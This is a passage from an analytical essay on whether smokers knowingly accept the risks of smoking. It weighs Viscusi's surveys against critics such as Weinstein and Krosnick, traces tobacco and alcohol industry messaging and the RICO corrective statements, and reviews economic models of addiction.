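A group of law firms commissioned the 1985 survey behind the article, and its first page was marked "In Anticipation of Litigation". Viscusi explained its history in 2005 in *Defendants' Written Direct Examination of W. Kip Viscusi*, his testimony for the cigarette companies in the US government's racketeering case. Lawyers at Jones Day, which had also worked for R.J. Reynolds, asked for his advice on hazard warnings in about 1986, and he came across the survey in their files. The industry paid him to check the results, then let him use the data in his own research without pay or conditions. He ran his own survey in 1991, without the industry's money or knowledge, and later published results from two more that the industry had funded.

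| Survey | Who paid | Lung cancer, out of 100 smokers | Death from any smoking illness, out of 100 smokers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985, national | Law firms | 43 | Not asked |
| 1991, North Carolina | No industry money | 38 | 54 |
| 1997, national | Tobacco industry | 47 | 50 |
| 1998, Massachusetts | Tobacco industry | 48 | 54 |
| Viscusi's scientific range | | 6 to 13 | 18 to 36 |

The surveys differ slightly, since in 1991 and 1998 interviewers asked about dying of lung cancer rather than getting it. The industry's money is a good reason to check the results, but other researchers have found similar ones. In a 1999 survey of people aged 14 to 22, the average answer to a very similar question was about 56. Neil Weinstein, the psychologist who testified for the government, agreed at the trial that the average is consistently between about 40 and 60. The two sides disagreed about what these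 answers mean.

### Whether people meant the numbers they gave

Weinstein argued in *Written Direct Examination of Neil Weinstein, Ph.D.* that many of the survey answers were guesses. In some surveys, as many as 37% of people put the risk of lung cancer at exactly 50%, and research has shown that people often say "50" when they have no idea. Many also struggle with simple percentages. In one study, 40% of smokers could not say how many people out of 100 would get a disease if the chance was 10%.

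Weinstein also pointed to a survey in which adults estimated, on average, that 48 out of 100 smokers would die of lung cancer. When interviewers asked people to divide the 100 deaths among lung cancer, car accidents, heart disease, stroke and all other causes, the figure for lung cancer fell to 23. He concluded that people with a settled belief about the risk would have given the same answer both times.

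Viscusi replied that the second question pushed the figure down. Interviewers told people to "think again", always put lung cancer fourth on the list, and stopped counting at 100, so some people had assigned all 100 deaths before they reached lung cancer. Even then, the average answer was well above the scientific range, and many of the deaths people moved from lung cancer went to heart disease and stroke, which smoking also causes. He added that if people were guessing, the averages would vary at random from one survey to the next.

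His criticism of the second question is fair, but his point about guessing is weaker, because a habit of answering "50" would also produce steady averages close to 50. The surveys support the conclusion that most people think lung cancer is a common result of smoking, but they do not show that the average person has a figure of 43 in mind when buying a pack.

### Which smokers, and which deaths

Weinstein also objected that the interviewers never defined "smoker". Most people probably picture a heavy smoker, for whom the correct answer is higher than for an occasional smoker.

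Whether people overestimate deaths from all smoking-related illnesses depends heavily on how the risk is defined. Viscusi compared the average answers of 50 to 54 with his range of 18 to 36 and concluded that people roughly doubled the risk. But Weinstein cited figures showing that smoking kills half of smokers, 250 in every 1,000 before the age of 70 and another 250 later, which would make the public's answer almost exactly right. In *The New Cigarette Paternalism* (*Regulation*, 2002), Viscusi reported that men thought smoking took 10.1 years off a life and women thought it took 14.8. He compared these answers with scientific estimates of six to eight years, but the men's answer matches the ten years that Grill and Voigt give for lifelong smokers.

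There is therefore much stronger evidence that smokers overestimate their risk of lung cancer than that they overestimate their risk of dying from smoking. The risk of death matters more to the choice argument, because a smoker who overestimates her risk of lung cancer and underestimates her risk of heart disease may still have a good idea of her chance of dying from smoking.

Some surveys found underestimates instead. In England, the median answer was that smoking would kill 100 out of 1,000 smokers before age 70, less than half the true number. In an American survey, half of smokers either agreed that "only about 1 out of 10 smokers die because of smoking" or said they did not know. Weinstein took this to mean that smokers' median estimate was about 10%. That goes too far, because it counts everyone who did not know as having a low estimate, and because the interviewers had suggested the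 low number.

### Too high and too low at once

Researchers can measure people's beliefs about three kinds of lung cancer risk from smoking. Absolute risk is a smoker's chance of getting the disease. Attributable risk is the difference between a smoker's chance and a non-smoker's. Relative risk is the ratio of a smoker's chance to a non-smoker's. Viscusi's question did not mention non-smokers, so it could not measure people's beliefs about relative risk.

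Krosnick, Malhotra and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptions of health risks of cigarette smoking*, used surveys in 2000, 2006 and 2009 to ask how many out of 1,000 adults who had never smoked would get lung cancer, and how many out of 1,000 who had smoked a pack a day for 20 years from the age of 20. Martinovich (2017), in *Why Aren't More Americans Ditching Their Cigarettes?*, an account published by Stanford University, reports more than 13,000 interviews, but the published results on these beliefs cover only about 2,230 people.

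Martinovich gives the example of someone who thinks smokers have a 30% chance of lung cancer and non-smokers a 10% chance. Krosnick and colleagues calculated from death rates that the true figures are about 3% and 0.4%.

| | Smokers | Non-smokers | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's belief | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 3 |
| True figures | 3% | 0.4% | 2.6 points | About 7 |

This person's figure for smokers is ten times too high, and the gap is almost eight times too big. But the figure for non-smokers is 25 times too high, so the ratio is less than half of what it should be. The true figures also depend on which smokers we mean. If we put smokers' true risk at 10%, the midpoint of Viscusi's range, instead of 3%, the true gap becomes 9.6 points and the true ratio 25, which makes the person less wrong about the gap but more wrong about the ratio.

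Most people in the surveys both overestimated the difference between smokers' and non-smokers' risk and underestimated the ratio. In 2000, current and former smokers put the risk at 48% for smokers and 22% for non-smokers on average. About 76% overestimated the difference, and 75% underestimated the ratio.

Krosnick and colleagues then tested which belief was more closely related to smoking. In the 2000 survey, people three-quarters of the way up the range of beliefs about the ratio were about 14 percentage points more likely to have quit than people a quarter of the way up. The same comparison for the gap showed a difference of only 0.3 points. In 2009, people who believed the ratio was higher were also about 23 points less likely to smoke at all, while the difference for the gap was less than one point. Beliefs about the gap were somewhat related to quitting in that survey, but beliefs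 about the ratio predicted smoking behaviour better in all three surveys.

The surveys questioned people only once, so the beliefs may have come after the behaviour, as Krosnick and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a smoker who cannot quit may persuade herself that non-smokers get lung cancer too. A health insurer also helped to pay for the study, so its results deserve some of the same caution as Viscusi's.

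The ratio is also sensitive to how people misuse numbers. Krosnick and colleagues reasoned that if people exaggerate both risks, dividing one by the other removes much of the exaggeration. But this depends on people multiplying the risks rather than adding to them. If the true risks are 3% and 0.4%, multiplying both by ten leaves their ratio at 7.5, while adding ten points to both cuts it to 1.25, even though the gap between them is still right. Some people did seem to be adding. About 16% of those in the 2000 survey said that half of all people who had never smoked would get lung cancer, which is hard to read as a real belief. When Krosnick and colleagues left out everyone who answered "500" to either question, the median ratio rose from 2.5 to 3.5, but 71% of people still underestimated it.

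A defender of personal choice could also say that a sensible buyer should care about the gap rather than the ratio, because seven times a tiny risk may still be tiny. The gap measures the extra harm that smoking causes. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that underestimating the ratio makes a choice uninformed. But if smokers do not use the gap when they decide, their overestimate of it is poor evidence that they weighed the danger and accepted it.

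### The risk to oneself

All of these questions were about smokers in general. In *Do Adolescent Smokers Know the Risks?* (1998), a reply to Viscusi, the psychologist Paul Slovic raised the same objection as Hanson and Kysar, that people underestimate their own risk. Earlier research had found this optimism strongest for dangers that people believe they can control and those they expect to show early warning signs, and smoking fits both descriptions. Slovic also argued that smokers may not understand how bad the diseases are, or how the harm builds up over hundreds of thousands of cigarettes.

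Slovic tested the last point on 321 high school students in a small town on the Oregon coast. Almost all of them, smokers included, agreed that smoking a pack a day would eventually harm a person's health. But among those who smoked six or more cigarettes a day, only 50 students, about a third agreed that there was "really no risk at all" for the first few years, and about 40% thought that the very next cigarette would probably do no harm. The belief about the next cigarette is close to the truth for any single cigarette. Believing that the first few years carry no risk is a more serious mistake, especially for someone who expects to stop in time. In another study, reported in Scientific American's *Dangerous Optimism*, 60% of adolescent smokers thought they could smoke for a few years and then quit if they wanted to, compared with 26% of adolescent non-smokers.

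Viscusi replied in his *Regulation* article that smokers seem optimistic about their own risk because researchers ask them to compare themselves with the average, and few people like to come out worse. Most drivers, for example, will not admit to being below average. When researchers ask people to rate their own risk and other people's separately, he wrote, the optimism disappears. He also cited polls in which, in 1990, 93% of smokers said that smoking was harmful to their health and, in 1993, 78% thought they were likely to have serious health problems if they kept smoking.

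Some of his critics' data supported him. In two earlier surveys, one of them by Weinstein and colleagues, adult smokers on average rated their risk the same as the average smoker's. Weinstein, Marcus and Moser (2005), in *Smokers' unrealistic optimism about their risk*, then tested this without asking smokers to make the comparison. In a national telephone survey of 6,369 people, including 1,245 smokers, interviewers asked some smokers about their own risk and others about the average smoker's. Smokers asked about their own risk of lung cancer gave lower estimates, on average, than those asked about the average smoker's.

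Smokers' estimates of their own risk also barely rose with the number of cigarettes they smoked a day, although the real risk rises a great deal. On average, they put their risk of getting any cancer slightly below their risk of lung cancer, which is impossible because lung cancer is a cancer. More than half agreed with the myth that exercise undoes most of the effects of smoking. Weinstein and colleagues concluded that smoking is not a choice made with full information about the harm. That is true, but few choices are made with full information, and Feinberg's scale requires only enough for what is at stake. Because smoking can kill, not knowing that heavy smoking is worse than light smoking is a serious gap.

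A finding that smokers as a group are too optimistic also does not show which of them are wrong. *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (Shepperd, Klein and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes unrealistic optimism in a group from unrealistic optimism in an individual. If a woman who smokes two cigarettes a day and a man who smokes forty both think their risk is below the average smoker's, only the woman is right. To find out who is wrong, researchers have to compare each person's belief with that person's actual risk.

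A 1997 study by Schoenbaum, which Weinstein cited in his testimony, compared smokers' expectations of living to 75 with their actual chances. It found that relatively heavy smokers greatly underestimated their risk of dying before that age. This evidence bears more directly on the choice argument than a question about 100 imaginary smokers, because it concerns the smoker's own life and includes every disease.

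### What the defence needs to show

Under the common-knowledge rule, Viscusi's surveys are good evidence for the companies, at least on lung cancer from 1985 onwards. They cannot show what people knew in 1942, when Rose Cipollone started smoking, or in 1952, when Wiley Grinnell did. None of the surveys from 1985 to 2009 can show what buyers of vapes and nicotine pouches believe today.

A national average is much weaker evidence for assumption of risk, which depends on the particular smoker. Her own statements and her family's are more useful.

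The personal-choice argument depends on valid consent, so it needs evidence that smokers understand their own chance of dying from smoking if they continue, how many years they could lose, and how likely they are to quit. The evidence so far suggests that most smokers know smoking is dangerous and many expect it to harm them, but heavy smokers in particular tend to underestimate how much.

A randomised experiment could do much to settle the dispute. Researchers would ask smokers to estimate their own chance of dying from smoking and how long they expect to continue, then calculate each smoker's actual risk from age, health and smoking history. In *Do cigarette smokers have unrealistic perceptions of their heart attack, cancer, and stroke risks?*, Strecher, Kreuter and Kobrin collected similar information from 2,785 patients in North Carolina, who completed a health risk appraisal and answered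 questions about their perceived risks. The experiment would also give a random half of the smokers their correct figures and follow both halves for several years to see who quits.

If Viscusi is right that smokers exaggerate the danger and act on their beliefs, giving them accurate figures should leave smoking unchanged or even increase it. If Krosnick and Weinstein are right, the informed smokers should quit at a higher rate than the others, which would mean that their earlier choice to smoke was based partly on a mistake. If the two halves did not differ, the result would be harder to interpret, because smokers who learn the truth and carry on may prefer to smoke or may be unable to stop.

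## How industries shaped what buyers believed about risk and choice

The surveys that Viscusi and his critics argued over began in 1985, about thirty years after cigarette companies set out to influence what smokers believed. The companies first told the public that nobody had proved cigarettes harmful. From the late 1970s they increasingly argued that smokers knew the danger and had chosen to accept it. Alcohol and food companies have made similar arguments. If these campaigns worked, some buyers knew less than the choice defence assumes, and the sellers were partly responsible.

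### "No proof"

In 1954 a group of cigarette manufacturers calling itself the Tobacco Industry Research Committee ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in nearly 450 American newspapers. According to *Don't Blame the Smoker*, it told an estimated 43 million people that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer. The industry kept up this denial until at least the 1970s.

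The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton ran much of the campaign. According to the notes to *The Parrot and the Igloo*, a book on climate-change denial, the firm installed the tobacco industry's supposedly independent research council one floor below its offices in the Empire State Building, with a Hill & Knowlton employee as executive director. The firm also helped writers produce books such as *Smoke Without Fear* and published a newsletter with items like "Lung Cancer Found in Non-Smoking Nuns".

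An item like that can be true but misleading, because it suggests that lung cancer is common among people who do not smoke. Krosnick and colleagues later found that people made the same mistake, though nobody can trace their answers to a 1950s newsletter.

The US government sued the manufacturers in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law written to fight organised crime. After a trial in 2004 and 2005, Judge Gladys Kessler of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government in August 2006. Her *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* held the companies liable for running a racketeering enterprise and for conspiracy.

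Kessler found that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for more than fifty years. They had also suppressed research, destroyed documents, and adjusted the nicotine in cigarettes to keep people addicted. But the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that she also found the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately chose not to sell less hazardous cigarettes. The judgment therefore helps smokers who say the companies misled them more than it helps smokers who say the companies held back a safer design. Liggett, which the Cipollone family sued, was not liable.

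Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009) reproduces finding 4034, in which Kessler concluded that the companies did these things to maintain their public positions on disease, addiction and low-tar cigarettes, to protect themselves from smokers' lawsuits and to avoid regulation. The denials were therefore partly a legal strategy.

"Light" and "low-tar" cigarettes made it easier for smokers to deny their own risk. Smokers who switch to these brands tend to draw harder, cover the ventilation holes or smoke more, and so take in much more tar than the packet indicates. Kessler found that the companies distorted the truth about these brands "so as to discourage smokers from quitting". A smoker who accepted that cigarettes cause cancer could still find a light brand reassuring if she thought the warning applied mainly to people who smoked stronger ones. Rose Cipollone had reasoned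 in a similar way about filters in 1955.

### Nineteen years of corrections

Kessler could not order everything the government requested because an appeals court had limited the remedies during the trial. She banned terms such as "light" and "low tar", and California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* reported that she required the companies to give the court detailed marketing data for ten years. The companies also had to publish "corrective statements" on five topics on which they had misled the public, including the health effects of smoking and the addictiveness of nicotine.

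The companies contested the statements for years. ACS CAN's *History of DOJ RICO Lawsuit* (2024), a fact sheet from the American Cancer Society's lobbying arm, dates their first appearance in newspapers and on television to November 2017. Someone who was 16 at the time of the ruling was 27 by then. In 2018 the companies put the statements on their websites permanently, and they attached them to cigarette packs for two years.

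Shop signs took longest, partly because an appeals court told Kessler to consider the rights of retailers, who had done nothing wrong. NACS, the convenience stores' trade association, acknowledges in *Tobacco Manufacturers Announce Updates to Settlement With Justice Department* that it and the tobacco companies fought the signs for 17 years. Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc., et al* reports that nearly 200,000 shops were covered and that the signs were displayed for 21 months, from October 2023 to the end of June 2025, almost nineteen years after the ruling. The signs included admissions that the companies had manipulated cigarettes to make them more addictive, according to the American Heart Association's *Tobacco Industry Data and Reports*.

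### Who wrote the warning label

Industry lawyers helped to shape the pack warning that companies later used in court as proof that smokers knew the danger.

In January 1964 the surgeon general's advisory committee reported that cigarettes were a health hazard. *Assumption of Risk and the Role of Health Warnings Labels* (Cummings, Gdanski and Sebrie, 2019) uses the industry's internal records to trace its response. Within days, the companies were planning how a warning could serve as a defence in future lawsuits, while still denying in public that cigarettes needed one. Their lawyers discussed drafting a law that would stop government agencies from requiring warnings as blunt as the committee's findings.

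In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, proposed a warning for cigarette packs and advertisements. According to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, the warning said that smoking "is dangerous to health" and "may cause death from cancer and other diseases". The industry found an unexpected ally in the American Medical Association. In February 1964 a senior official there wrote to the commission that a warning would do little good because the hazards of excessive smoking were "common knowledge". The Cry Wolf Project's *Letter from Dr. F.J.L. Blasingame* notes that the association had recently received a $10 million research grant from the tobacco industry.

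Congress acted before the commission's rule took effect. Its 1965 law required packs to carry the words "Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", but required no warning in advertisements. For four years, it also barred federal agencies, states and cities from adding their own requirements. The historian Sarah Milov told Jordan Friedman that the industry preferred to deal with Congress because Congress was friendlier than the agencies.

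Cigarette packs said "may be hazardous" rather than "is dangerous", and that wording suited both of the industry's arguments. It did not contradict companies' claim that the science was unsettled, yet it was clear enough for their lawyers to show a jury twenty years later as evidence that smokers had been warned. A smoker who read both the pack and the industry's statements could reasonably have concluded that experts disagreed.

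Cummings and colleagues argue that juries should hear this history, though they accept that Congress was ultimately responsible for the law. They note that the Supreme Court's *Cipollone* decision blocked claims over inadequate warnings only for the period after 1969, when Congress passed a second labelling law, so people who began smoking earlier can still argue that the companies should have told them more.

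### Alcohol and cancer

Alcohol raises the risk of several cancers, including breast and bowel cancer, and researchers have accused the industry of obscuring the link. The best-known study, by Mark Petticrew and colleagues, examined what 27 organisations funded by the alcohol industry told the public about cancer. *Bibliometric Analysis of Corporate Social Responsibility and Its Impact on Community Health* summarises their conclusion that the organisations denied or left out the link, distorted the size of the risk, or distracted readers with other causes. The organisations tended to play down breast and bowel cancer and emphasise rarer types.

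Drinkaware, a British charity on the list, rejected the findings. Larsen, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of alcohol and breast cancer risk information on Drinkaware's website*, argued that the study had ignored much of the charity's information and misrepresented the order and prominence of its points. Larsen worked for Drinkaware and so had an interest in defending it, but readers can check the complaint against the website. *Distilling the curriculum*, a later analysis of school materials, found that Drinkaware's lesson on the harms of alcohol for children aged 9 to 11 did not mention cancer, while its secondary school lesson listed "getting cancer" as a long-term harm without naming any type.

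The evidence is firmer on what the alcohol industry says about warning labels, because it has argued against them in public. *News Media and the Influence of the Alcohol Industry* counted the arguments in news coverage of two proposals for cancer warnings on bottles, a study in the Canadian territory of Yukon and a bill in Ireland. The most common industry argument, that the warning was inaccurate, misleading or unproven, appeared 18 times in the Yukon coverage and 25 times in the Irish coverage. Other arguments were that labels do not work, that alcohol has health benefits, and that the link with cancer is too complex for a label.

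The last of these points has some merit, since a light drinker cannot learn from a few words on a bottle how small her own extra risk is. But an industry that opposes a cancer warning as unproven cannot easily claim later that drinkers accepted the risk of cancer. Everyone knows that whiskey makes people drunk, but not necessarily that drinking raises the risk of breast cancer.

### From denial to choice

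The tobacco industry did not start out by blaming smokers. Dorfman, Cheyne and colleagues (2014), in *Cigarettes Become a Dangerous Product*, examined news reports, testimony to legislators and internal industry documents from 1952 to 1965, and found that arguments about personal responsibility were absent. This makes sense, because a company cannot consistently call its product harmless and blame customers for the harm it does them.

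*The Origins of Personal Responsibility Rhetoric in News Coverage of the Tobacco Industry* (Mejia, Dorfman and colleagues, 2014) examined American newspaper articles from 1966 to 1991. Of 793 articles, 210 contained personal-responsibility arguments. Industry representatives began to use these arguments regularly in 1977, and by the mid-1980s personal responsibility was their main public argument. About one in six of the 210 articles appeared in 1988, the year of the *Cipollone* trial.

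In *Food industry messaging pulled from Big Tobacco playbook* (2014), Pamela Mejia describes how the tobacco industry changed its argument according to the threat it faced. In the 1970s, when it was fighting regulation, it defended smoking as a matter of personal freedom. In the 1980s, when it was fighting smokers and their families, it described smoking as an informed choice. In *Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation* (2015), Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues found that the argument also varied by audience. The industry seldom used the words "personal responsibility", preferring "freedom of choice". It used that phrase in publicity to mean a smoker's liberty, but in court to mean that the smoker alone was to blame.

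The dates are uncertain. A 2010 conference abstract, *Tobacco industry's strategic use of personal responsibility rhetoric*, covers nearly the same early period and describes the industry as already portraying smoking in individual terms. The abstract gives no counts, and part of the difference may come from definitions, since a company can deny responsibility for an illness without saying that the smoker is responsible. The 1977 date also applies only to American news. *Inhaling Democracy*, a history of cigarette advertising in West Germany up to 1975, quotes the industry there defending its advertisements as helping smokers make informed choices.

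The industry's own documents show that it hoped the new argument would influence the public and jurors. SourceWatch's *Personal Responsibility*, an entry in a wiki critical of corporate lobbying, quotes a 1987 public relations plan that aimed to "sustain/strengthen existing positive attitudes", among them "free and informed choice". Philip Morris spent $60 million in 1991 and 1992 on a touring exhibition of the Bill of Rights, with a poster contest for children on the "Spirit of Liberty". In 1994 Murray Bring, a lawyer at the company, told its board he worried that jurors could approach "the issues of addiction and choice" differently if the Food and Drug Administration declared nicotine addictive.

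James Morgan, a chief executive of Philip Morris, testified that he saw no moral obligation to warn people about addiction because "everybody knows that". When a lawyer asked whether he wanted customers to rely on what the company told them, he answered, "No, I don't accept the word 'rely.'" He wanted them to weigh the company's statements along with everything else they heard. This view leaves smokers responsible for sorting true statements from false ones, including the company's own false statements.

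### Smokers' rights and consumer freedom

The industry also paid others to make the argument. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* describes smokers' rights groups as networks that looked like a popular movement and that companies could quickly mobilise against smoking restrictions. The largest in the United States was the National Smokers Alliance, which the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller set up in 1993 with money from Philip Morris. In 1995 the lobbyist Richard Berman founded the Guest Choice Network, also with Philip Morris's support, to enlist restaurants and bars against smoking bans. It later became the Center for Consumer Freedom and defended food companies against their critics while restaurants were lobbying for immunity from obesity lawsuits.

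Industries sometimes paid people with independent reputations to make their case. From about 1990 the Tobacco Institute, the tobacco industry's trade association, promoted the idea that a new disability law protected smokers from employers who refused to hire them. *Tobacco industry attempts to frame smoking as a 'disability'* describes the institute's 1992 plan, which set aside $200,000 for a speaker named Fox to give legal seminars, write and talk to the media. The institute wanted smokers to count only as people whom others perceive as disabled. According to the plan, if smoking were an actual disability, the industry would have to "pay [the] price of [an] 'addiction' label". The institute wanted the benefits of treating smokers as a vulnerable group without conceding that they could not easily stop.

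The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also opposed policies against hiring smokers. According to *Should Employers Be Permitted not to Hire Smokers?*, Philip Morris gave the ACLU's national office $75,000 a year for three years from 1988 to support work on civil liberties in the workplace, and the two cooperated on legislation. The sponsor of a New Hampshire law to protect smokers said that a Philip Morris lobbyist had brought him the bill. In *Smoking or My Job?*, McDaniel, Cadman and colleagues (2015) studied 1,159 news items on these hiring policies and found that reporters often quoted the ACLU but rarely mentioned the tobacco money. The ACLU objects to employers' control over private life generally, so it might well have taken the same side without the grant, but readers who did not know about the money could not consider whether it had any influence.

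These campaigns did not always succeed. In New Orleans, casinos, bars and restaurants formed a Freedom to Choose Coalition to oppose a smoking ban, but the city passed it. According to *Securing Smokefree Laws Covering Casinos and Bars in Louisiana*, the coalition's founders included Harrah's, which ran the state's only land-based casino, and its members included a wholesalers' association that Altria sponsored.

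The method has since spread to vaping. *New image, same tactics* reports that in 2020 the Australian Retailers Association signed an A$250,000 contract with Burson Cohn & Wolfe, the successor to Burson-Marsteller, to lobby for the legal sale of nicotine e-cigarettes. The firm had also worked for Philip Morris International. In 2023, two other Australian retail groups refused to tell a Senate inquiry how much they had received from tobacco and vaping companies.

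### "Drink responsibly"

Public health agencies, not brewers, came up with the idea of responsible drinking. *Should I drink responsibly, safely or properly?* (Jones, Hall and Kypri, 2017) traces the campaigns to the early 1970s and notes that the alcohol industry has increasingly taken them over. The tobacco company Philip Morris also owned Miller Beer. A 1997 company report, cited by SourceWatch, predicted that alcohol would be the next target of lawsuits and listed promoting personal responsibility among the tobacco tactics that could help Miller.

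The alcohol industry's slogan "drink responsibly" is vague. Many participants in *Viewing alcohol warning advertising reduces urges to drink in young adults*, an online experiment, took it to mean drinking within personal limits, which the slogan did not specify. Drinkers can compare their intake with a numerical guideline, such as the British advice to drink no more than 14 units a week. The slogan instead leaves them to set their own limit, and then makes any harm look like their failure to keep to it.

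The slogan may also be a poor way to reduce drinking. In the same experiment, advertisements that showed the harms of alcohol reduced people's urge to drink immediately afterwards, though this does not show that they would drink less in everyday life. However, Kersbergen and Field (2017), in *Visual Attention to Alcohol Cues and Responsible Drinking Statements Within Alcohol Advertisements*, note that public health campaigns can also increase drinking in the short term, possibly because they too show people drinks. A slogan's failure to reduce drinking is therefore weak evidence that its sponsor wanted it to fail.

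### What the funding proves

None of this refutes the personal-choice argument. Mill published it almost a century before the "Frank Statement", and an argument is no worse because a company paid to spread it. Many people also hold the view sincerely. *Older smokers could be the strongest supporters for U.S. government regulation* reports focus groups in which one man said, "I can't blame the tobacco companies; it is still me," while another told a woman who took all the blame that she had never had a responsible decision to make, "because you didn't know what you were smoking." The 1987 public relations plan referred to strengthening "existing" attitudes, which suggests that the industry was building on what many Americans already believed.

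Industry funding affects how much weight apparent agreement deserves. If a civil liberties group, a restaurant association and a smokers' club all say that smoking is a private choice, a legislator may think that three independent groups have reached the same conclusion. If one company helped to pay for all three, she has less evidence of public opinion than she thought, although the argument is no stronger or weaker.

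It also affects what a company can claim its customers knew. Defenders of the tobacco industry can point to Viscusi's surveys and the *Grinnell* ruling as signs that the denials did not persuade smokers. Denials that a smoker heard but did not believe did not invalidate her consent, however dishonest they were.

A company could keep people smoking without persuading them that cigarettes were harmless. It only had to give them a reason to think that their own brand was safer, or that they could wait for better proof before quitting. Weinstein and colleagues found the clearest mistakes in smokers' beliefs about their own risk, but the evidence does not show that the campaigns caused those mistakes. Circulation figures and internal plans show what companies tried to do, and newspaper counts show what reporters printed, but none of these measures what smokers believed.

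The corrective statements provide a partial test of whether smokers already understood the risks. Researchers could compare surveys from before and after November 2017 to see whether smokers' beliefs about addiction and light cigarettes changed, particularly among those who remembered seeing the statements. If their beliefs became more accurate, they had not been fully informed before, even fifty years after the first warning label. If nothing changed, the companies could say that smokers already knew, but it might also mean that few people read statements on cigarette packs.

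Until someone has that evidence, the outcome of a case may depend on who has to prove what the smoker believed. A seller that deceived a buyer should not be able to claim that she accepted the risk, but a smoker who has died cannot say whether she was deceived. It seems fairer to make the company prove that she saw through its statements than to make her family prove that she did not. The company chose to create the doubt, and Kessler found that it did so partly with such lawsuits in mind.

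How much a smoker knew about the danger also depends on when she started. In 1958 cigarette packs carried no warning, and manufacturers were publicly assuring smokers that nothing was proved. In 1975 packs carried a warning, but the industry still disputed it. In 2024 an adult buying her first pack may have stood next to a sign in which the companies admitted that smoking kills and that they had designed cigarettes to be addictive. The companies have a much better claim that she knew the danger, at least if she was buying cigarettes, because the signs did not cover vapes.

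## Addiction and products designed for compulsive use

A smoker can know everything on the court-ordered signs and still be unable to quit. If nicotine has taken away her power to stop, her later purchases are not the free choices that the personal-choice argument relies on. Gambling raises the same problem without any drug, and some critics of the food industry say that processed food does too. The strength of this objection depends on how much control addiction takes away and on what the seller did to cause that loss.

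### Wanting to stop and stopping

In 2022, 67.7% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked wanted to quit, according to *Adult Smoking Cessation*, a report by VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Over the preceding 12 months 53.3% had tried, but only 8.8%, or roughly one in six of those who tried, had succeeded in staying off cigarettes for at least six months. Among adults aged 25 and over, 16.8% of smokers with a graduate degree succeeded, compared with 4.0% of those who had not finished high school.

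The CDC also reports that 66.5% of adults who had ever smoked had quit by 2021, which is compatible with a yearly quit rate of 8.8%. If 8.8% of a group quit for good every year, half would have stopped after about seven and a half years and 84% after twenty. But smokers do not all have the same chance of quitting, and the yearly rate was only 5.6% among those aged 45 and over. The 66.5% also comes from a survey, so it leaves out smokers who died before they could quit. Defenders of personal choice can fairly say that most smokers eventually stop, though critics can fairly reply that many stop late or not at all.

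Most smokers wish they had never begun. Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues (2017), in *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke*, asked 1,331 American smokers in 2014 whether they would start again if they had it to do over. About 71.5% said no, 8% said yes and 21% did not know. Two earlier American surveys found regret among 91% and 85% of smokers, but they offered different answer options, so the lower 2014 figure does not show that regret has declined.

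Regret alone does not make a choice involuntary. The 2014 survey's findings on how people started smoking are more damaging to the choice defence. Most of the smokers said they had started without much thought, and more than half had not considered how long they would smoke. Their memories may be unreliable after so many years, and people who regret a decision may prefer to recall it as thoughtless.

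### What the makers knew about nicotine

Cigarette companies understood early that nicotine kept their customers smoking. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal memo, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." Six months later the surgeon general's committee, which had not seen the company's research, called smoking a habit. In 1972 William Dunn, a psychologist at Philip Morris, urged his colleagues to think of the cigarette as "a dispenser for a dose unit of nicotine". According to a 1978 Brown & Williamson memo, very few consumers knew nicotine was addictive.

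The 1978 memo supports the ruling in *Grinnell* that the danger of addiction was not common knowledge in 1952. The documents, together with Judge Kessler's finding that the companies adjusted nicotine to keep people addicted, are good evidence of engineered compulsion, meaning product design intended to keep people using when they would rather stop. They do not show how hard any particular smoker found it to quit, because a company can intend to addict its customers and fail with many of them.

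### Addiction as a plan

The economists Becker and Murphy (1988) argue in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* that addicts are still choosing, and that even strong addictions usually result from a consistent plan that takes the future into account. In their model, past smoking builds up a stock, which fades if the smoker cuts down. A bigger stock makes the next cigarette more attractive but lowers the smoker's general well-being. A rational smoker therefore smokes a cigarette if the pleasure is greater than its full price, which is the money it costs plus the value she puts on the harm it will do her later.

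The model can explain why a short period of stress may lead to a lifelong habit. Suppose a person's smoking tends to grow when the stock is above 50 and to die out when it is below 50. A soldier arrives in a war zone with a stock of 20, smokes heavily under strain, and comes home with a stock of 60. His smoking continues to rise even though the strain is over. If he had come home with a stock of 45, he would have gradually stopped smoking. The threshold also explains why strong addictions tend to end abruptly, since a smoker near it moves quickly towards one side or the other.

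Becker and Murphy accept that many addicts are unhappy, but argue that people often turn to an addictive product because of a divorce or a death and would be even unhappier without it. They compare a smoker who wants to quit but cannot with a single person who wants to marry but does not. In their account, both will act when they find a way to do so whose long-term benefits outweigh the short-term cost.

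Becker and Murphy's "A Theory of Rational Addiction" gives the personal-choice argument less support than its title suggests. "Rational" here means consistent, and they say that their definition does not exclude someone who cares almost nothing about the future. The model also does not require that the decision to start was sound. One of their examples is a teenager who becomes permanently addicted because of peer pressure. As an adult, he is in much the same position as Feinberg's prisoner, whose choice looks free only if we take his situation as given.

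### Ten now or fourteen later

Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, tested whether smokers look ahead. If they do, they should smoke less as soon as a legislature announces a future tax increase, because expecting to smoke less later makes smoking less attractive now. Earlier tests had used the following year's prices, but states had enacted only 8 of 160 tax changes at least a year in advance, so smokers could hardly have known about the rest that early. Gruber and Köszegi instead looked at the weeks and months between when a tax passed and when it took effect, using birth records that state how much each mother smoked. Consumption fell before the price rose, so these smokers did take the future into account.

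But a smoker can look ahead and still fail to do what she planned. Gruber and Köszegi added present bias to Becker and Murphy's model. A present-biased person gives full weight to what happens now and counts everything later at a fraction of its value. Gruber and Köszegi note that the economist David Laibson used 0.6 for that fraction.

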